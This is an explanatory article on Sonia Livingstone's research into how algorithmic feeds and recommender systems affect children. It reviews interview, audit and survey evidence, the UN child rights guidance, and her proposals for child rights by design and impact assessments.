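# Sonia Livingstone on recommender systems and algorithmic feeds in children's lives

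## How does a feed decide what a child sees, and how does Livingstone approach the question?

A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will respond to and uses the prediction to choose and order what that user sees. On TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and similar platforms, recommender systems fill the algorithmic feed, a stream of posts or videos that starts when the app opens and continues without the user searching for anything. Many children use these feeds every day, and researchers, companies and governments disagree about how the feeds affect them. Sonia Livingstone and various co-authors argue that current feeds can make things worse for children who are already struggling, and that teaching children to cope will not be enough unless companies and regulators also change the design.

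Livingstone is a social psychologist who studies media and communications as a professor at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). She does much of her research in large collaborations, including EU Kids Online, which studies children's and parents' experience of the internet across Europe, and its international counterpart, Global Kids Online. LSE also lists 23 books, advisory work for the UK government, the European Commission and the regulator Ofcom, and a seat on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. She directs Digital Futures for Children, a research centre that LSE runs jointly with the 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for digital products that respect children's rights. The centre's stated aims include supporting "an evidence base for advocacy". The tie to the charity does not discredit the research, but it is a good reason to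 compare the research with work by people outside the campaign, and to keep Livingstone's claims separate from the charity's.

### From a pool of videos to a ranked feed

Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared the feeds of X, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Reddit and found that all five work in much the same way. They start by narrowing the pool of items, because a large platform can hold billions, far too many to examine closely for each user. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), the platform first removes items that break its rules and then runs a quick, shallow calculation to pick out candidates.

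The system then predicts how the user will react to each candidate. TikTok says publicly that the signals for its For You feed include the videos a user has recently watched, finished, liked or skipped, the user's language and region, and details of the video such as its sound, length and hashtags. It also uses other users' behaviour. If two users have engaged with the same two videos and one has also engaged with a third, the system may predict that the other will respond to the third as well. It uses all these signals to estimate how likely the user is to like, share, skip or finish the video, or to watch it for a certain time.

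A single score combines the estimates. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × (expected seconds of viewing) + …

Here P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the company sets. The highest-scoring items go to the top, with some late adjustments. TikTok replaces a video that is too similar to its neighbours, for example one with the same sound, and platforms insert advertisements. The user then watches, skips or leaves, and the system uses this behaviour to make its next predictions.

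Liking, sharing and watching are forms of engagement, the behaviour a platform measures and tries to increase. Companies use engagement as a substitute for enjoyment, which they cannot observe directly. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy know of no platform that asks users after every item whether they liked it. TikTok's screen suits this method well because it shows one video at a time and waits for a swipe, which gives a viewing time for every video. Companies also use engagement because it is close to what an advertising business sells, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* adds that they reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. YouTube, by contrast, combines its forecast of viewing time with an estimate of how much the viewer will value the video.

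An example with invented numbers shows how the loop can go wrong. Suppose a feed ranks 30-second videos by predicted viewing time alone. After each viewing, the system moves its prediction for that kind of video halfway towards the time just recorded. A fourteen-year-old who normally watches football has had a terrible week. The feed occasionally includes unfamiliar videos to discover new interests, and this time it shows a sad one about loneliness, which it predicts the teenager will watch for 6 seconds. The teenager watches all 30. The prediction for similar videos rises to 6 + ½ × (30 − 6) = 18 seconds, which puts them above football at 14. The teenager then watches the next sad video for 26 seconds, and watches a football clip they would have enjoyed a week earlier for 4.

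| Kind of video (invented numbers) | Predicted seconds at the start | After the first sad video | After a second sad video and a football clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Comedy | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Baking | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sad | 6 | 18 | 22 |

After two viewings, sad videos have moved from the bottom of the list to the top. The viewing times would have been the same, 30 and 26 seconds, for another teenager who found the videos absorbing and felt better for watching them. The system has measured attention, which alone doesn't show whether a viewer is distressed or interested.

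Real systems have more information to use, and users can push back against what they recommend. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, tested this using experimental accounts and videos on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Skipping videos on a topic reduced how many appeared in the feed. Pressing "Not Interested" did too, and often worked better. When the accounts went back to watching, the content sometimes returned, more often for accounts that had only skipped. None of these topics is much like loneliness, and experimental accounts don't have moods that could affect what they watch. Still, the result suggests that children can steer a feed if they notice what is happening and keep responding to it.

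Engineers who build these systems know that viewing time is a poor measure of interest. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) reviews attempts to correct for the length of the video, or for the seconds a viewer takes to realise it is dull. Those corrections are meant to estimate interest more accurately, not to detect distress. *SafeScreen* (2026) comes closer to Livingstone's concern. It assumes that equating longer viewing with satisfaction is reasonable for general audiences but fails for vulnerable ones, including children and trauma survivors. The paper uses this assumption to motivate a new design and does not measure how often the failure occurs. *First, do no harm* (2026) proposes a formula called RankAid, which moves risky items down and therapeutic ones up for users in crisis, whatever the items' engagement potential. To apply it, a platform must first estimate how vulnerable each user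 is.

### From pull to push

Livingstone, Stoilova and colleagues (2022), in *Young people experiencing internet-related mental health difficulties*, describe the early internet as a "pull" technology because users had to look for each thing they wanted, whereas television "pushed" a schedule at viewers. The two have since become more alike. Streaming lets viewers pull what they want from television, and social media has become "as much a push as a pull technology". The report comes from ySKILLS, an EU-funded project on young people's digital skills, and relates this shift to the skills children need. Schools taught children to search well and judge what they found, but a child who never typed a query needs to know why a video has appeared and how to stop the next one.

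The wording "as much as" matters because children still pull content by searching and following accounts, and in the worked example the push was a response to something the teenager did. But a child now has to do very little to prompt a feed, since even lingering counts as a request. How far the balance between pull and push has shifted also depends on the product. On X, half of the posts considered for the For You feed come from accounts the user does not follow. Ungruh and Pera (2024) point out in *Ah, that's the great puzzle* that the standard settings on YouTube Kids restrict search, so recommendations become the main way for a young child to find a video.

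A push system has to rely on assumptions about its users. Stoilova, Livingstone and colleagues (2022), in *Platform Power and Experiences from the Margin*, argue that platforms generally "assume by default that the user is a competent adult" and that companies rarely see a commercial reason to provide for anyone else. They describe "risky-by-design" affordances, which are things a platform's design makes possible or likely that expose users to risk, such as personalised repetition of upsetting content. Ungruh and Pera, computer scientists in Delft, independently reach a similar view that adults' behaviour and preferences shaped most of the recommender systems children encounter.

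Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because TikTok hides overtly mature content from users aged 13 to 17 and keeps videos by under-16s out of the For You feed. But these rules determine which videos can be recommended, not how they are ranked. TikTok's published list of signals, which it calls non-exhaustive, does not include the viewer's age, and TikTok describes scoring the same way for teenagers and adults. A sad video that breaks no rule would pass the filter and then be scored for a teenager in the same way as for an adult. TikTok's account fits much better with the narrower claim that platforms have adapted the pool of eligible videos for children more than the ranking.

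### Risk is not the same as harm

Livingstone's work from EU Kids Online onwards distinguishes risk from harm, so she does not conclude that feeds damage children. A risk is an encounter that may hurt a child, and harm is the hurt itself, which follows only in some cases. Whether it follows depends on the child's circumstances, including earlier mental health difficulties, digital skills and the protection that other people provide. Livingstone and colleagues add that some exposure to risk may be how children learn to cope, if they are mature enough and their situation allows it. They are equally cautious about benefits, since a child may not gain from an opportunity online.

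The 2022 report supports the distinction with survey evidence. Laurinavičius and colleagues analysed a 2010 EU Kids Online survey of 25,000 European children aged 9 to 16, looking at sexual content and bullying. Children with more emotional, social and behavioural problems were more likely to encounter these risks online and to report being upset. But the strongest predictor of encountering either risk online was having encountered it offline. Researchers who looked only at screens would have missed this link and attributed to the internet problems that began offline.

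Researchers who count upsetting videos in a feed are therefore measuring risk, and the count reveals little about harm unless they also know something about who was watching. Ungruh and Pera similarly point out that a recommendation that harms one child may suit another.

But engagement ranking complicates the distinction, because a feed, unlike a broadcast schedule, can change how much upsetting material it offers a child according to how that child reacts. If children in distress linger longer on sad videos, the ranking will show them more of these videos, and vulnerability will raise both their exposure and the chance that it hurts them. The 2010 survey predates today's video feeds, so it cannot show whether this happens. Livingstone's interviews with young people who have had mental health difficulties are more directly relevant.

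### What a feed owes a child

Livingstone also starts from the premise that children hold rights, and that protection is only one of them. The legal basis is the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The Cambridge Pro Bono Project's *Child Rights in a Digital World* (2022) counts 196 states parties to the Convention, which the United States has signed but never ratified. The Convention does not specifically address the internet, but the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) explains how states should apply it to the digital environment. The consultation for that guidance included 709 children in 28 countries.

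The guidance covers children's rights to find information, to have their views heard, to play and to keep their lives private, alongside protection from violence and exploitation. A feed can therefore fail a child by leaving out something useful. Moving one video up pushes another down, and an item far enough down is effectively hidden. Safety filters can also hide useful material. In an interview with Millwood Hargrave in *Children's rights in the digital age*, Livingstone gives the example of a child who looks at sexual images online. An adult sees a risk, but the child may be worried about their own development and have nobody to ask. A feed that removed everything related to sex would spare the child those images but could also remove answers to their questions.

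Only one paragraph of the general comment, the 53rd, names recommendation systems. It asks states to ensure that they do not put paid content with a commercial or political motive ahead of children's choices or their right to information. The sad videos in the worked example were not paid content, so this paragraph would not reach them. Other passages might:

- Paragraph 10 warns that automated filtering and profiling can discriminate when the data about a child are biased or partial.
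- Paragraph 40 mentions design features that guide a child "towards more extreme content", but in a passage on advertising.
- Paragraph 42 calls for a legal ban on profiling children for commercial purposes. Whether that covers a feed that earns its money from advertisements, or only the advertisements, is open to argument.
- Paragraphs 61 and 62 go furthest. They ask states to ensure that automated filtering does not manipulate children's opinions, and that nobody uses such systems to influence children's behaviour or emotions.
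- Paragraph 68 lists profiling and information filtering among routine practices that may interfere with privacy.

The treaty binds the states that ratified it, and the general comment sets out what the Committee takes the treaty to require. Livingstone calls general comments "legally binding" in the Millwood Hargrave interview, but Livingstone, Third and Lansdown (2024) use the more careful phrase "authoritative interpretation" in *Children vs adults*.

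Accounts of Livingstone's part in writing General comment No. 25 also differ, but they are compatible. LSE's profile says she "supported the drafting", while Millwood Hargrave writes that Livingstone led the drafting group. The 5Rights Foundation, in *Five years of General comment No. 25*, reports that it chaired the steering committee. Livingstone was a leading drafter among several, and the Committee adopted the text as its own. She had already argued for such a document in a 2017 report with Gerison Lansdown and Amanda Third for the Children's Commissioner for England. So when she holds platforms to the general comment, she is using a standard she helped to write. It has the Committee's authority, but it is not independent confirmation of her views.

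The rights can also conflict, as with the distressed teenager. RankAid would protect that teenager by estimating vulnerability and adjusting the feed to calm a crisis. Paragraph 62 treats inferences about a child's inner state as a threat to freedom of thought, and read literally, it would rule out both the estimate and the calming adjustment. Limiting repetition for every child would avoid the need for an estimate, but it would sometimes interrupt a child who was simply interested.

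## What did young people tell Livingstone about their feeds, and how far does the evidence go?

Between November 2021 and April 2022, Livingstone and colleagues interviewed 62 young people about their mental health and their lives online. They spoke to 30 of them in Norway and the other 32 in the UK, and the ages ranged from 12 to 22. Most had recently had treatment, and all the Norwegians had a diagnosis. Their experiences included self-harm, eating disorders, bullying and sexual abuse. The team wanted to learn whether digital skills help people in this position, and much of what they heard was about feeds. These interviews are the main evidence behind Livingstone's claim that feeds can make things worse for children who are already struggling.

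In Norway, therapists passed invitations to patients who had had bad experiences online, and 14 participants came through a group for young people with difficult life histories. Two organisations recruited the UK participants. The interviews lasted 45 to 105 minutes and covered good and bad sides of technology, but interviewers also asked each person to describe a particularly challenging situation online. The participants were 46 girls and 16 boys, most of them aged 16 to 19.

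The team looked for people who had run into trouble, so the interviews cannot show how common such trouble is. For ethical reasons, the researchers approached people who were in therapy, recovering or only mildly unwell, and they think they probably missed many of those who were coping worst.

### Triggers and the feed

Participants often talked about "triggering", the distress that particular content causes someone because of their earlier mental health difficulties. Triggers can be very hard to predict. A 14-year-old boy whose close friend had recently died said that a video game upset him every time he opened it, because the menu showed his friend as last online 20 days ago. That text wasn't chosen by a recommender system, and a moderator would have found nothing wrong with it.

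A feed also shows similar content repeatedly. The most detailed case is a 14-year-old girl who had been interested in baking when she was 12. Her recommendations moved from baking to dieting and fitness, and the diets gradually became more extreme. She was eating three meals a day while watching people who had a strawberry for brunch, and she began to think she was doing something wrong. TikTok videos also introduced her to a calorie-tracking app, and she became obsessed with counting calories. She had noticed that the videos were changing but did not know why, and it took her a long time to see how they had affected her relationship with food.

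The story is disturbing, partly because it starts with a harmless interest in cake. But it is one person's memory of events about two years earlier. Nobody has a log of what the feed showed her, what she searched for or how long she watched, and some 12-year-olds start dieting for reasons unrelated to TikTok. Her account is consistent with what engagement ranking could do, but it cannot establish that the ranking caused her illness.

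Livingstone and colleagues call the algorithms participants described "out of sync" with a young person's state of mind, because a feed keeps responding to earlier behaviour whether or not the person can cope with what it shows them now. A 19-year-old Norwegian explained that she barely thinks about certain content when she is doing well. When she is doing badly, she sometimes manages to switch to a game, but at other times she looks at more and more of it and feels worse.

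The other image is a "distorting mirror", which magnifies problematic content. The young people did not deny that their interests and moods had shaped their feeds, but they objected to the magnification. One of the two UK focus groups that accompanied the interviews described a "nasty cycle" between pages about recovery and pages that triggered them. This is a difficult problem for engagement ranking, because someone looking for help with an eating disorder will watch videos about eating disorders.

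### Trends and extreme material

Some upsetting videos reached participants because they were popular with everyone. A 17-year-old boy described a trend in which people posted pictures of themselves taken when they were close to breaking down. Others joined in, and the trend spread to more platforms. A 19-year-old with a history of self-harm came across self-harm posts because someone had tagged them with the name of a band she liked. The posts frightened her, but she got used to them "surprisingly quickly", partly because nobody else seemed to remark on them.

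Participants had also seen far worse, including a suicide on live video that one young woman said stayed on TikTok for three or four hours. But recommender systems were only one of the routes to such material, so a more careful feed would not prevent much of it from reaching young people. A 17-year-old girl knew how users pass links between platforms to reach videos that one platform has removed. Others had met extreme content through friends, hashtags or a site that connects strangers by video. Some young people look for it deliberately, and the 17-year-old thought they did so to test their limits.

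One story shows how hard it is to trace influence by asking people. A 17-year-old Norwegian and her friend were hospitalised after harming themselves together. The friend later linked this to videos then circulating on TikTok of other young people doing the same. The 17-year-old had not felt influenced by anyone's posts and told the interviewer, "I thought we were original!" Either of them could be right. Interviews may miss effects that people never noticed, or record effects that people inferred afterwards because the explanation seemed to fit.

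### Why skill was not enough

Many participants had tried to retrain their feeds, and some had succeeded. An 18-year-old whose For You page had filled with risky content started spending more time on other topics, and the balance shifted towards those. A 19-year-old man recommended pressing "Not interested" repeatedly, which he said gave "some control over some posts". Others muted words, unfollowed people whose pictures made them feel inadequate, or deleted an app after each use. These accounts get some support from the TikTok audit described earlier, in which skipping and "Not Interested" both reduced unwanted topics.

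Yet Livingstone and colleagues conclude that even sophisticated skills did not reliably protect these young people. One difficulty was that they had to guess how the system worked. A 15-year-old girl wanted to know what the algorithms pick up and doubted that anyone really knew. A 14-year-old boy was certain that platforms listen in and read messages to decide what to show. The researchers quote him as an example of critical understanding of the business model, but no one can tell from an interview whether he was right about the technology.

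Participants knew they should scroll past bad content, but they were least able to steer the feed when they most needed to. One girl compared being told to scroll past to putting an alcoholic in a liquor store and expecting them not to buy anything. Skill could also lead them further into trouble, as it did for the girl who knew how to find removed videos.

The interviews are good evidence that skilled young people can still get hurt, which counts against the view that digital education will solve the problem. But they are weak evidence on whether skill lowers the risk, because the researchers recruited people who already had difficulties. A teenager whose skills had kept them out of trouble would have been unlikely to appear in the sample. The study also had no comparison group, and the team judged skill from what people said in conversation. Skill might help a great deal on average, and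 the interviews could still look much the same.

### The argument about platform literacy

Livingstone, Jessen and colleagues (2026) describe two related processes in *Can platform literacy protect vulnerable young people against the risky affordances*. Platforms promote trending and viral content, which amplifies encounters with extreme risk. They also personalise content, which intensifies these encounters by finding an individual's vulnerabilities.

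The distinction is useful because users have more control over one process than the other. Skipping sad videos gives the system information about one person's tastes, but it does much less to keep out a shocking video that is spreading because millions of other people have reacted to it.

Livingstone and her co-authors argue that young people respond by acquiring platform literacy, which means understanding how a platform's interface, algorithms and business model shape what they encounter there, and being able to act on that understanding. They learn by comparing platforms, experimenting, talking to friends, and thinking about how their experiences online relate to their own histories. As they do, they become hypervigilant, always trying to anticipate the next upsetting thing. When their efforts fail, they tend to blame themselves. A 14-year-old boy interviewed in 2022 said that if you keep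 looking at things you don't like, "it's your own fault really." But participants also expected better education, clinical support, regulation and design.

The self-blame is the most interesting finding for policy. If young people already hold themselves responsible for their feeds, lessons in managing a feed could make them feel worse when the techniques fail, unless the lessons also explain the techniques' limits. The evidence on hypervigilance is harder to interpret because several of the people interviewed in 2022 had post-traumatic stress, and constant watchfulness is a familiar symptom of it. They may have been watchful before they used the platforms, or the platforms may have made them so, and both could easily be true of the same person.

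The article has the same seven authors, kind of participants and themes as the 2022 report, so it is best read as a further analysis of the same interviews rather than separate confirmation. The conference paper by Stoilova and colleagues certainly draws on those 62 people. The three publications therefore provide roughly one body of evidence.

### What other methods add

A different team, Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026), has since heard very similar things. For *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, they interviewed 27 people in the UK aged 14 to 19 between March and September 2025. Each participant sent in two to ten screenshots of their own TikTok "For You" or Instagram "Explore" page beforehand, and the interview centred on those. This helps with one weakness of the earlier study, because participants had recent recommendations in front of them and didn't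 have to rely entirely on memory.

Participants said their moods and recommendations could reinforce each other. A 19-year-old woman explained that on a bad day you might "hesitate a couple of times on some videos" that reflect how you feel, "and then it just spirals". Comforting videos could also lead to more of the same. But content from a bad period often resurfaced after the person had moved on, which is close to what Livingstone and colleagues mean by "out of sync". Arguing with a video could also bring more like it, as happened to an 18-year-old man who said, "TikTok doesn't know that I'm commenting because I dislike it."

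Most of the young people had ways of managing their feeds, but most found these methods slow and unreliable. *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time*, a University of Bristol policy briefing, reports that selecting "Not interested" had limited effect and that feeds drifted back to triggering content. These findings are gloomier than the TikTok audit's, but the audit used scripted accounts and less emotional topics.

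The Bristol study also has limits. Participants volunteered, some through youth mental health organisations, and chose which screenshots to send. The researchers used the screenshots to prompt conversation and did not analyse them, so there is no count of how much upsetting content the feeds contained. They also did not systematically record participants' mental health histories. They cited the platform literacy article, and knowing its findings may have influenced what they noticed. Still, the participants and interviewers were new, and the agreement between the two studies makes it much less likely that the spirals were peculiar to Livingstone's sample.

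*Algorithmically structured exposure*, a companion paper from the same project, reports that perceived risk was greater among participants who had low mood, were younger or had lower literacy. This suggests that literacy helps somewhat, even though the most knowledgeable participants still felt they had little control. Basic awareness of algorithms seems to be widespread. Dublin People's *Teenagers call for greater control over social media* (2026) covers University College Dublin focus groups with 87 Irish school students who were not selected for mental health difficulties. The students told researchers they knew they were "training the algorithm".

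All of this evidence relies on what young people say. Researchers can avoid relying on it by running an avatar test, in which they set up accounts posing as children and record what the platform recommends. In 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, set up accounts posing as a 15-year-old girl and had them engage with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. The charity classed as harmful 97% of the videos that Instagram Reels then recommended, and 96% of those on TikTok's For You page.

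Those numbers describe the feed of an account that had already shown an interest in this material, so they do not mean that 97% of what teenage girls see on Instagram is harmful. The charity campaigns for stricter regulation and made its own judgements about what counted as harmful. A scripted account also keeps watching when a child might get bored, message a friend or decide to stop. The test does show that the two systems could give an account registered to a child an almost unbroken run of such videos. This makes the spirals described in the interviews technically believable, which interviews alone could not do. The test can't show how many children experience these spirals or how they are affected.

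Audit research may also bear on the "out of sync" idea. Winstone and colleagues cite work suggesting that recommender systems can infer a user's age and signs of vulnerability from their behaviour. If so, a system that doesn't respond to a teenager's distress may have the relevant information but not use it to respond.

### Does the feed lower the mood, or the mood change the feed?

A single survey might find that unhappy teenagers see more upsetting videos, but it couldn't show whether the videos made them unhappy, whether unhappy teenagers watch more of them, or whether trouble at home explains both. Livingstone is one of the researchers on a study designed to address this problem by following the same UK pupils for a year. Kostyrka-Allchorne, Stoilova and colleagues (2024) describe the plan in *Dynamic Interplay of Online Risk and Resilience in Adolescence (DIORA)*, with pupils aged 13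 and 14 answering questionnaires at the start, after six months and after twelve.

The researchers planned to use what statisticians call a cross-lagged panel model, among other methods. In simplified form it consists of two equations:

later depression = a × earlier depression + b × earlier online activity

later online activity = c × earlier online activity + d × earlier depression

The number b measures whether a pupil's online activity predicts a change in depression beyond what their earlier depression predicts. d does the same for the reverse direction, from depression to online activity. If both are above zero, online activity and depression may be increasing each other. One version of the model also compares each pupil with their own usual level, so lasting differences between pupils, such as a difficult family, are not mistaken for an effect of the internet.

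This is a real improvement on a single survey, but it is still observational. If bullying starts at school in October, it could push a pupil towards darker videos straight away and into depression by spring, and b would rise even though the videos had no effect. The six-month gap is also very long compared with a loop that can run its course in one evening. DIORA relies on questionnaires because the team did not think it feasible to measure activity or mental health objectively.

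The questionnaire has a more basic limitation as evidence about feeds. Pupils report how often in the past two weeks they did things such as watching "sad or dark content", but their answers don't show whether a recommender system chose the video, a friend sent it or they searched for it.

Digital Youth's *Exploring Adolescents’ Digital Activity and Mental Health* (2025) summarises the first round, which took place in March 2024 with 552 pupils from six schools. The results help balance those of the clinical interviews. Pupils chatted and played games much more often than they engaged in risky activities. Most pupils (76%) thought that being online had been at least slightly good for their mental health, and 49% saw no negative effects at all. Still, 48% were at least somewhat worried about how being online affected them, and about a quarter had symptoms of depression.

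The main finding over time is that pupils who compared themselves more with others online, for example on looks or popularity, went on to have more symptoms of depression and anxiety. This comes from a summary in Digital Youth's *Our researchers*, which gives no effect sizes. The summary also reports that the link between screen time and mental health was negligible once the researchers accounted for what pupils did online and how it made them feel. Irmer and Schmiedek (2026), in *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use predicts*, reached a compatible result with younger adolescents. How strongly they reacted to comparing themselves with people who seemed to be doing better predicted rising depressive symptoms, but how much they used social media did not.

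None of the DIORA findings in these summaries is about recommended content, but the one on comparison is relevant to the girl who liked baking. The videos that troubled her showed people eating very little and apparently doing well, and she compared herself with them. A platform looking only for graphic or forbidden material would probably have allowed many of these videos.

Broader research has not settled whether social media harms young people's mental health. Most of it measures time spent, which reveals little about the effects of ranking because two hours of messages from friends count the same as two hours of an algorithmic feed. Cheng and Humphrey (2026), in *New large study finds little evidence that social media and gaming cause*, reject the simple story that scrolling and video games drive teenagers' anxiety and depression. But Neuroscience News' *Two Hours of Daily Social Media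 Linked to Teen Depression* reports on a study of almost 1,200 children in Melbourne, in which those who used social media for at least two hours a day had a higher risk of severe depressive symptoms a year later. The risk was most concentrated among girls aged 12 and 13.

A randomised trial can test cause and effect more directly, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Born in Bradford (2026), a long-running health research programme in the north of England, planned to start a trial of social media restrictions with 12- to 15-year-olds in September 2026 and to have results in spring or summer 2027. If the teenagers' mental health improves, the cause could be fewer recommended videos, less contact with unkind classmates or more sleep.

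## How does Livingstone think companies should design and assess feeds?

Livingstone's proposals would move much of the work of managing a feed from young people to the companies that build it. Her fullest proposals are in *Child Rights by Design* (2023), guidance for designers that she wrote with Kruakae Pothong for the Digital Futures Commission, a research collaboration funded by the 5Rights Foundation. Livingstone led the commission's research team.

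The guidance turns the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and General comment No. 25 into eleven principles: equity and diversity, best interests, consultation, age-appropriateness, responsibility, participation, privacy, safety, wellbeing, development and agency. It covers any product that children are likely to use, even if the company intended it for adults. One designer told the researchers that there was plenty of guidance on preschool toys, but that for digital products they "would not know where to look".

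### Personalisation, stopping and safety

Livingstone and Pothong give advice on feeds under several principles. Under participation, they warn that recommendation systems can serve children information "in restrictive or distorting ways, or even destructive ways". Under equity, they suggest turning profiling off by default and giving children and parents an easy way to object to automated decisions. Under privacy, they treat profiling users to prolong engagement as a commercial threat to children. Ranking a feed by predicted viewing time is very close to this kind of profiling.

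If a company followed this advice, a 13-year-old would start with a feed that wasn't based on what they had watched. This should weaken the spirals that young people described in the interviews, but it would do little about upsetting trends. An unpersonalised feed that relied on popularity could show more of them. Some children also like personalisation. When the researchers asked 13- and 14-year-olds in Yorkshire what they would change about the internet, one wanted TikTok to show "more stuff that you like instead of posting random videos".

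The principles of wellbeing and agency deal with persuasive design. Companies should avoid features that encourage compulsion or disrupt healthy routines, and should ask whether children struggle to stop using the product. The guidance's example is excessive gamification, but autoplay raises the same concern because a child has to act to stop watching. A younger child in Yorkshire put TikTok on the bad side for wellbeing "because you spend more time than you think". The guidance doesn't define an acceptable answer to the question about stopping, so a company could truthfully answer that most children stop without trouble and ignore those who don't.

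Livingstone and Pothong say designers should consider the safety risks from harmful content, contact with dangerous people, bad conduct between users and exploitative contract terms, including risks that arise when people misuse the product. But they do not want companies "boxing children into a safe digital corner", and they warn that moderation can interfere with children's rights to speak and to find information.

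A company can adapt a feed to a child's age only if it knows that age. Livingstone and Pothong suggest age assurance (estimating or checking how old users are) and want designers to test that it works and protects privacy. They also tell companies to collect only the data they need. They are sceptical of companies that track behaviour closely and then claim they cannot tell children from adults. Their scepticism is fair, but inferring age from viewing habits is itself a form of profiling.

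A company could avoid some of this by giving everyone the protective settings and checking age only when someone wants to change them. But it would then collect more data about adults, who might resent having to prove their age. Age is also only a rough guide to what a child can handle. A Year 3 pupil in London told researchers that a game might be right for their age but "not be actually appropriate for me".

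### An impact assessment, step by step

The guidance also tells companies to carry out a child rights impact assessment, a structured check of how a product or policy affects each of children's rights. Governments were the first to use these assessments, but Mukherjee, Pothong and Livingstone (2021), in *Child Rights Impact Assessment*, argue that technology companies should use them too, starting early in the design process, when changes are easier. They also want a review after launch to identify the actual effects.

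Livingstone and her co-authors describe eight steps. The list below applies them to an invented company's feed for 13-year-olds, which starts each new video automatically. The company's decisions are illustrations and do not come from Livingstone or her co-authors.

1. Prepare questions about the whole range of children's rights. The company asks about play, information and privacy as well as safety.
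2. Check whether the proposal needs a full assessment. This one does, because all its intended users are children.
3. Find out what information is available. Different teams already know how late teenagers watch and how often they press "Not interested".
4. Gather evidence and consult children. The company talks to a varied group of 13-year-olds, including some who have had eating disorders, and to clinicians. It also runs an avatar test.
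5. Assess the likely good and bad effects on children's rights.
6. Recommend changes or alternatives to the person who will make the decision.
7. Plan how to monitor the feed. The company names in advance a result that would make it withdraw autoplay, such as a marked rise in viewing after midnight.
8. Publish a report that explains the product and the method, with a non-technical summary that children can understand.

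Consultation in this sense differs from market research or usability testing. A usability test could show whether 13-year-olds can find the switch that turns autoplay off. In a consultation, they could say that autoplay should be off by default, and the company would later have to tell them what it did with their suggestion.

Steps 5 and 6 might produce something like this:

| Right | Possible effect of the invented feed | Possible change |
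|---|---|---|
| Play | Children easily find videos they enjoy | Let children choose topics themselves |
| Health | They lose sleep, or see one dieting video after another | Turn autoplay off by default and limit repetition |
| Information | They come across advice they would not have searched for | Leave search open on difficult topics |
| Privacy | The company records every pause | Delete viewing times after a short period |
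| Being heard | The system treats an angry comment as interest | Let children say why they dislike a video |

The hardest choice here is whether to limit dieting videos. Doing so would help a child like the girl whose feed gradually shifted from baking videos to extreme diets. But a system might confuse them with videos about recovering from an eating disorder, and hide support from someone who needed it. An Essex pupil saw a similar problem with removing information about drugs from YouTube. The pupil said that if someone then approached you, "you wouldn't really know how to react".

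Limiting repetition is less drastic than removing the topic, and children could still search for help. But a child who never searches would also see fewer recovery videos. The company should therefore track those videos separately rather than count every fall in eating-disorder content as a success.

### Who decides what is best for a child?

The company might try to settle the matter by declaring that its limit is in children's "best interests", which the Convention makes "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. *The best interests of the child in the digital environment* (Livingstone, Cantwell and colleagues, March 2024) explains what the phrase means and how companies misuse it. Its co-authors include Beeban Kidron, the founder and chair of 5Rights, which funded the work.

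They take their definition from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. Acting in a child's best interests means aiming for the full enjoyment of all the rights in the Convention and for the child's development as a whole. A company cannot use the phrase to set aside a right it finds inconvenient, because that right is part of the definition. In most decisions, the company just has to respect the child's rights. It needs to judge what is in the child's best interests when rights conflict with each other, or when someone else's interests conflict with the child's.

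Livingstone and colleagues say the state should make this judgement, for example through a regulator or a children's commissioner. Whoever makes it should consult children, review the evidence, explain how they weighed the rights, and be accountable for the result. The company should carry out an impact assessment, propose ways to reduce any harm, and refer contentious cases to the public authority.

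In the invented case, the dieting videos involve a real conflict between health and information. If the sales team objects that turning autoplay off would reduce viewing by a fifth, the company may ask the authority to consider its commercial interest in that viewing time, but the child's interests should carry more weight. The company can't present the lost revenue as a loss to children's right to play.

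Their main example of misuse is Meta, which condensed best interests into six considerations for its product developers. One of the six puts children's needs ahead of the company's commercial interests. Meta's examples include private accounts by default, a tool that suggests taking a break, and restrictions on adults messaging teenagers. Livingstone and colleagues call these valuable but point out that none of them limits how Meta makes money from children's data.

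The 2023 guidance is less strict about who decides. It asks designers to show how they weighed children's rights against other pressures, which seems to be the task the 2024 report gives the state. The two are compatible if designers do the first weighing and the authority settles disputes. But a company that adjusts its ranking every week could not wait for a ruling on each change. Livingstone and colleagues expect agreed design standards to cover much of this, so that companies need not start from scratch. Feeds would need a standard on matters such as how often a system may repeat a distressing topic.

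NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and TikTok, has argued in court that "best interests" is so subjective that companies would have to guess what it means. Livingstone and colleagues reply that an independent decision based on an impact assessment is meant to remove the subjectivity. That seems too optimistic, since two careful panels could disagree about the dieting videos. Still, a panel would have to give reasons that others could challenge, and companies would know what it had decided.

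### Who checks the assessment?

A company that assesses its own product usually wants to launch it, so it may treat the assessment as a formality. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this problem, quoting Lisa Payne, a child policy expert, who found that officials can use assessments "to justify decisions that have already been made". They also note a lack of evidence that such assessments benefit children's rights.

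Government experience shows how hard it is to judge success by counting assessments. The Welsh government carried out about 260 between 2012 and 2017. In England, Payne, in research for UNICEF UK, could identify only five on government bills between June 2015 and May 2017. Over the same two years, the Scottish government published 18 that found a positive or neutral impact. Officials may have already fixed the harmful proposals, which would mean the assessments were working, or they may just as easily have written the assessments to support what they already planned to do.

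Publishing the assessment would help outsiders judge it. Mukherjee and colleagues also tentatively suggest that an independent audit of how companies' practices affect children's rights could encourage improvement. They compare this to an existing public index that ranks technology companies. Such an audit need not examine the algorithm, and the 2021 report does not make the stronger demand that it should. The invented company could publish a clear summary of its autoplay settings without revealing how heavily its ranking favours viewing time, and outsiders would struggle to check whether the feed had changed.

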